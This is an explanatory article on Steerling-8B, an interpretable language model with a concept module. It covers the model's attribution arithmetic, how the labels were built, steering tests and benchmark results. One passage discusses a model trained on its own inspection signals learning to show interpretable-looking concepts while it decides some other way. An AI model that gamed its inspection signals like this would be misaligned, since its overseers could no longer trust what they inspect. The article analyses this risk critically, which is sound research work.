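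In an ordinary transformer, the final hidden state h at each position goes straight to a linear output layer. This layer has a vector W for each token in the vocabulary and gives the token a score of h · W, called its logit. A higher logit makes the token more probable.

Steerling has a concept module between the two. One small network computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 known concepts, which have names. Another does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which form during training without labels. Each concept also has an embedding, a learned vector as long as h. The module multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results, giving a known part k̂ and an unknown part û. The residual ε is whatever they leave out, h − k̂ − û. The output layer then receives

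h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

A known concept has one activation per token, so it is a concept neuron, and its embedding plays the same role as a neuron's row of V. The finished model uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones at each position.

Because the output layer is linear, a concept's contribution to a token's logit is the concept's activation multiplied by the dot product of its embedding and the token's W. The table shows this calculation for an invented example with two-dimensional vectors. The hidden state is (2, 1), and W is (2, −1) for "lease" and (0.5, 1) for "game".

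| Part | Activation | Embedding | Amount added to h̄ | Contribution to "lease" | Contribution to "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-landlord law (known) | 0.9 | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| Formal tone (known) | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| An unknown concept | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Residual | – | – | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Total | – | – | (2, 1) | 3.00 | 2.00 |

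The model scores "lease" higher than "game". Setting the tenant-landlord activation to zero lowers the score for "lease" to 1.20 and the score for "game" to 1.55, so "game" would now score higher. We can get these scores from the table without running the model again, but the residual has to keep its old value. If the module recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual would grow by exactly the amount removed, and the output wouldn't change.

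### Where the concept labels come from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for a general language model, so Guide Labs built one with a system called Atlas, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, or chunks, and had a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model write 10 to 15 tags for each. This produced 14 million different tags. Guide Labs grouped tags with similar meanings, discarded incoherent groups, had the Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. It also added about 126 labels for tone, demographic groups and safety-related topics. It then trained a smaller model to assign the labels and used it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

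Guide Labs tested the names with human annotators. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words that are unusually common in chunks with that label. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases and noise in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated how well various names fit the words, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts.

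The names are sensible descriptions of the word lists, but the labels on individual chunks, which Steerling learned from, are fairly rough. The Mistral model rated the labels assigned to new chunks 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present and 2 that the connection is weak. Human ratings of earlier stages were about 0.4 points higher than the Mistral model's.

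### How the known concepts learn their labels

A label applies to a whole chunk, while activations belong to single tokens. The module therefore treats activations as probabilities and calculates the chance that the concept occurs at least once among the chunk's hidden tokens:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With activations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, this is 0.71. Training pushes the result towards 1 if the chunk has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. Guide Labs describes a missing label as "unknown" rather than "absent", but this loss treats it as absent.

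The unknown part learns to match what remains of h after subtracting the known part computed from the true labels. Training also penalizes the two parts for carrying the same information.

Leakage is a risk here too, because training to predict text can make a known concept carry information that its name doesn't cover. To limit this, Guide Labs formed h̄ from the true labels instead of the model's own activations, at first always and later half of the time. In a smaller test model, reducing this share to zero during pretraining lowered a score for how well the concepts matched their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. Guide Labs still phased out the true labels over the last 150 billion tokens of Steerling's training, because they aren't available when people use the model. Steerling's score didn't fall, but the score is too crude to rule out leakage.

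The residual creates another problem. When the module uses its own activations, the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts are, so the output layer would receive the same vector as in an ordinary transformer. Training the model to predict text would then not lead it to encode anything useful in the concepts. Guide Labs therefore randomly drops the residual during training, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% afterwards, so that the model has to make some predictions without it.

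*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no residual. But in a test with a smaller model, leaving out the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, from about 36% to 31%. The concepts evidently didn't contain all the information the model needed.

### Performance and the cost of the module

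Steerling was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens for about three weeks on 320 GPUs, and then on another 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 49.3% for DeepSeek 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Guide Labs says it is within about 10% of six comparable models on average, all of which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is correct for the average, but the best of them scored almost 16 points higher, and none is newer than early 2025.

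These models differ in much more than the concept module, so comparing them can't isolate the module's effect on performance. Pairs of smaller models, trained with and without the module, are more informative. Ismail and colleagues trained such pairs at three sizes, for both diffusion and left-to-right models, and the accuracy curves in each pair nearly overlapped. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs fitted scaling laws to a larger set of models and concluded that the module lowers performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale.

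This is plausible, but Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest models in those fits, and Guide Labs reports no 8-billion-parameter model without the module. The fits predicted Steerling's own loss quite well (2.61, against an actual 2.72). This shows that models with the module scale predictably, but it doesn't show how well Steerling would have done without it.

Guide Labs also claims, more surprisingly, that models become easier to understand as they get larger. It used four measures: how well the known concepts predict their labels, how little the known and unknown parts overlap, how much of each prediction passes through the module, and how well the words each concept promotes match its name. In the smaller models, all four improved with more computation.

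Steerling's own results are more mixed. The module carried 87.6% of each prediction, compared with the 91.5% expected from the smaller models, and the match with names scored 3.77 out of 5, compared with an expected 3.87. During pretraining, the match peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and then declined, and the overlap between known and unknown parts rose sharply in the last third. More training therefore doesn't guarantee improvement, even on these measures. Guide Labs blames the overlap on its training schedule.

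### How much of a prediction passes through the concepts

Before instruction tuning, the module's share was 87.6%, and the residual accounted for the other 12.4%. After instruction tuning, the module's share was 89.3%. The share is the sum of the absolute contributions of the known and unknown parts to a token's logit, divided by the total absolute contributions of those two parts and the residual. For "lease" in the example, this gives (1.90 + 0.40)/3.00, or 77%.

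Using absolute values to calculate the share can overstate the module's contribution. If the known part contributes 5, the unknown part −4 and the residual 1, the module's share is 90%, yet the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2. A better test is to remove the residual from the finished model. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is good evidence that the model's predictions depend mostly on the module.

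But Guide Labs doesn't report separate shares for the known and unknown concepts. This is a serious gap because only the known concepts had names before training. The unknown part learns to reproduce whatever the labels miss, so the module's share could be close to 100% even if the named concepts contributed little.

The unknown concepts can be named after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) looks at which tokens each concept's embedding promotes most, and finds concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. On a coherence score calculated from the model's representations, most unknown concepts scored 0.20 to 0.30 and most known ones 0.35 to 0.45, but a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp and useful. These names raise the same doubts as GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's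 neurons, because they are based only on the strongest examples.

### Steering tests

Guide Labs steers Steerling towards a concept by adding the concept's embedding to the hidden states in several layers. A language model then scores the generated text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expresses the concept and on how well it reads. The table gives the pretrained model's average scores for 72 random concepts, followed by the result after the last 150 billion tokens of training.

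| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly works, but describing the concept in the prompt gave better text and a higher harmonic mean. Even after further training, steering only about matched the score the earlier model got with a prompt. Steering the pretrained model also failed for some rarer concepts, and roughly a third never activated however strongly Guide Labs steered.

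Part of the further training steered the model by adding a concept's embedding, then rewarded it for activating that concept and for writing words typical of it. In a separate comparison, this steering training raised the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24.

Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The concept score is lower than in the table. Quality is higher than in the table both with and without steering, but steering lowered it by more (0.26 points, compared with 0.14 for the table's pretrained model).

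Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that controlling concepts cut the share of harmful prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. The two techniques were suppressing the concepts behind a harmful answer and copying the whole pattern of activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that". The second technique doesn't depend on the concepts being named correctly. Guide Labs doesn't report how often the model then refused harmless requests, and says it has only begun to stress-test the approach.

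### Exact attribution and correct labels

Soon after the release, a forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objected that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The risk is that the model learns to produce signals that look right while computing its decisions some other way.

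The linear path partly addresses this objection. The output layer computes the logits partly from the concept activations, so changing an activation changes the logits by exactly the predicted amount. If a known concept's calculated contribution to "lease" is 1.80, its unit adds 1.80 to that logit. An ordinary probe doesn't guarantee this.

However, this would be equally true if the unit had a different name. If we relabel "tenant-landlord law" as "Mediterranean cuisine" in the example, every number in the table stays the same. Exactness is also easy to achieve. If we subtracted a few random vectors from any transformer's final hidden state, called them concepts and put the rest in a residual, the contributions would still add up perfectly. Guide Labs accepts that an attribution can be correct while the unit's name is incomplete, and gives the example of a "sports" unit that also carries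 information about gender.

In one of Guide Labs' own examples of this problem, subtracting the embedding for academic and commercial publishing made the model more likely to write unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The unit must normally make those words less likely, which nobody would guess from its name. Guide Labs responded by ignoring such negative effects when suppressing a concept. This improves the text, but the name still doesn't describe everything the unit does.

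Some direct evidence also supports the names. A language model rated how well the words that known concepts promote matched the concepts' names, and the score was 3.73 out of 5 even before Steerling-8B was trained on steering. However, the rater was given only the top words. Guide Labs also reports that the known concepts predict their labels on new text with an AUROC of 0.962.

An AUROC of 0.962 can go with low precision here because most of the concepts are very rare. The chunks used to test the labelling model have about eight labels each, which suggests that the average concept is on one chunk in 4,000. With that AUROC, a threshold could catch 80% of the chunks with a given label and 5% of those without it. For a concept of average frequency, fewer than 1% of the chunks that activate it would then have the label. A stricter threshold would raise precision and lower coverage, but Guide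 Labs doesn't report precision or coverage at any threshold.

Its other detection measure, the average prediction error over all known concepts, is even less informative. Steerling's error is 0.002, and a baseline that gave every concept the same small probability on every chunk, without using the text, would score about 0.0023.

Even a perfect label might not explain why the model chose a word. The module reads the last hidden state, which in an ordinary transformer already contains everything needed to choose the token. Steerling could choose "lease" in earlier layers and then activate "tenant-landlord law" because that concept is associated with the word. The concept would still contribute to the logit, but it would describe a choice the model had largely made already. The same uncertainty applies to the skill neurons in RoBERTa.

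Outside researchers have started to use the model. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) added examples that encourage action to Steerling's prompt, which made it more overconfident, and measured which concepts' contributions changed. Even with medical examples, the biggest changes were mainly in broad procedural and reasoning concepts. These changes may help explain the overconfidence, or the concepts may have vague names that fit many kinds of text. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tried to correct Steerling's errors by replacing its activations with chosen values. According to the paper's subtitle, mechanistic methods cannot do this. However, the paper describes all 33,732 known concepts as medical, when only about 8% are.

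As with CB-LLM's "Overpriced" neuron, a proper test of the concept names would measure precision and coverage on human-labelled text, including awkward cases such as car leases for "tenant-landlord law". A good control for steering would be to add the embedding of a closely related concept, such as property law, and score the output for tenant-landlord law. If it scored about as high as output steered with the tenant-landlord embedding, the tenant-landlord unit would have a broader meaning than its name.
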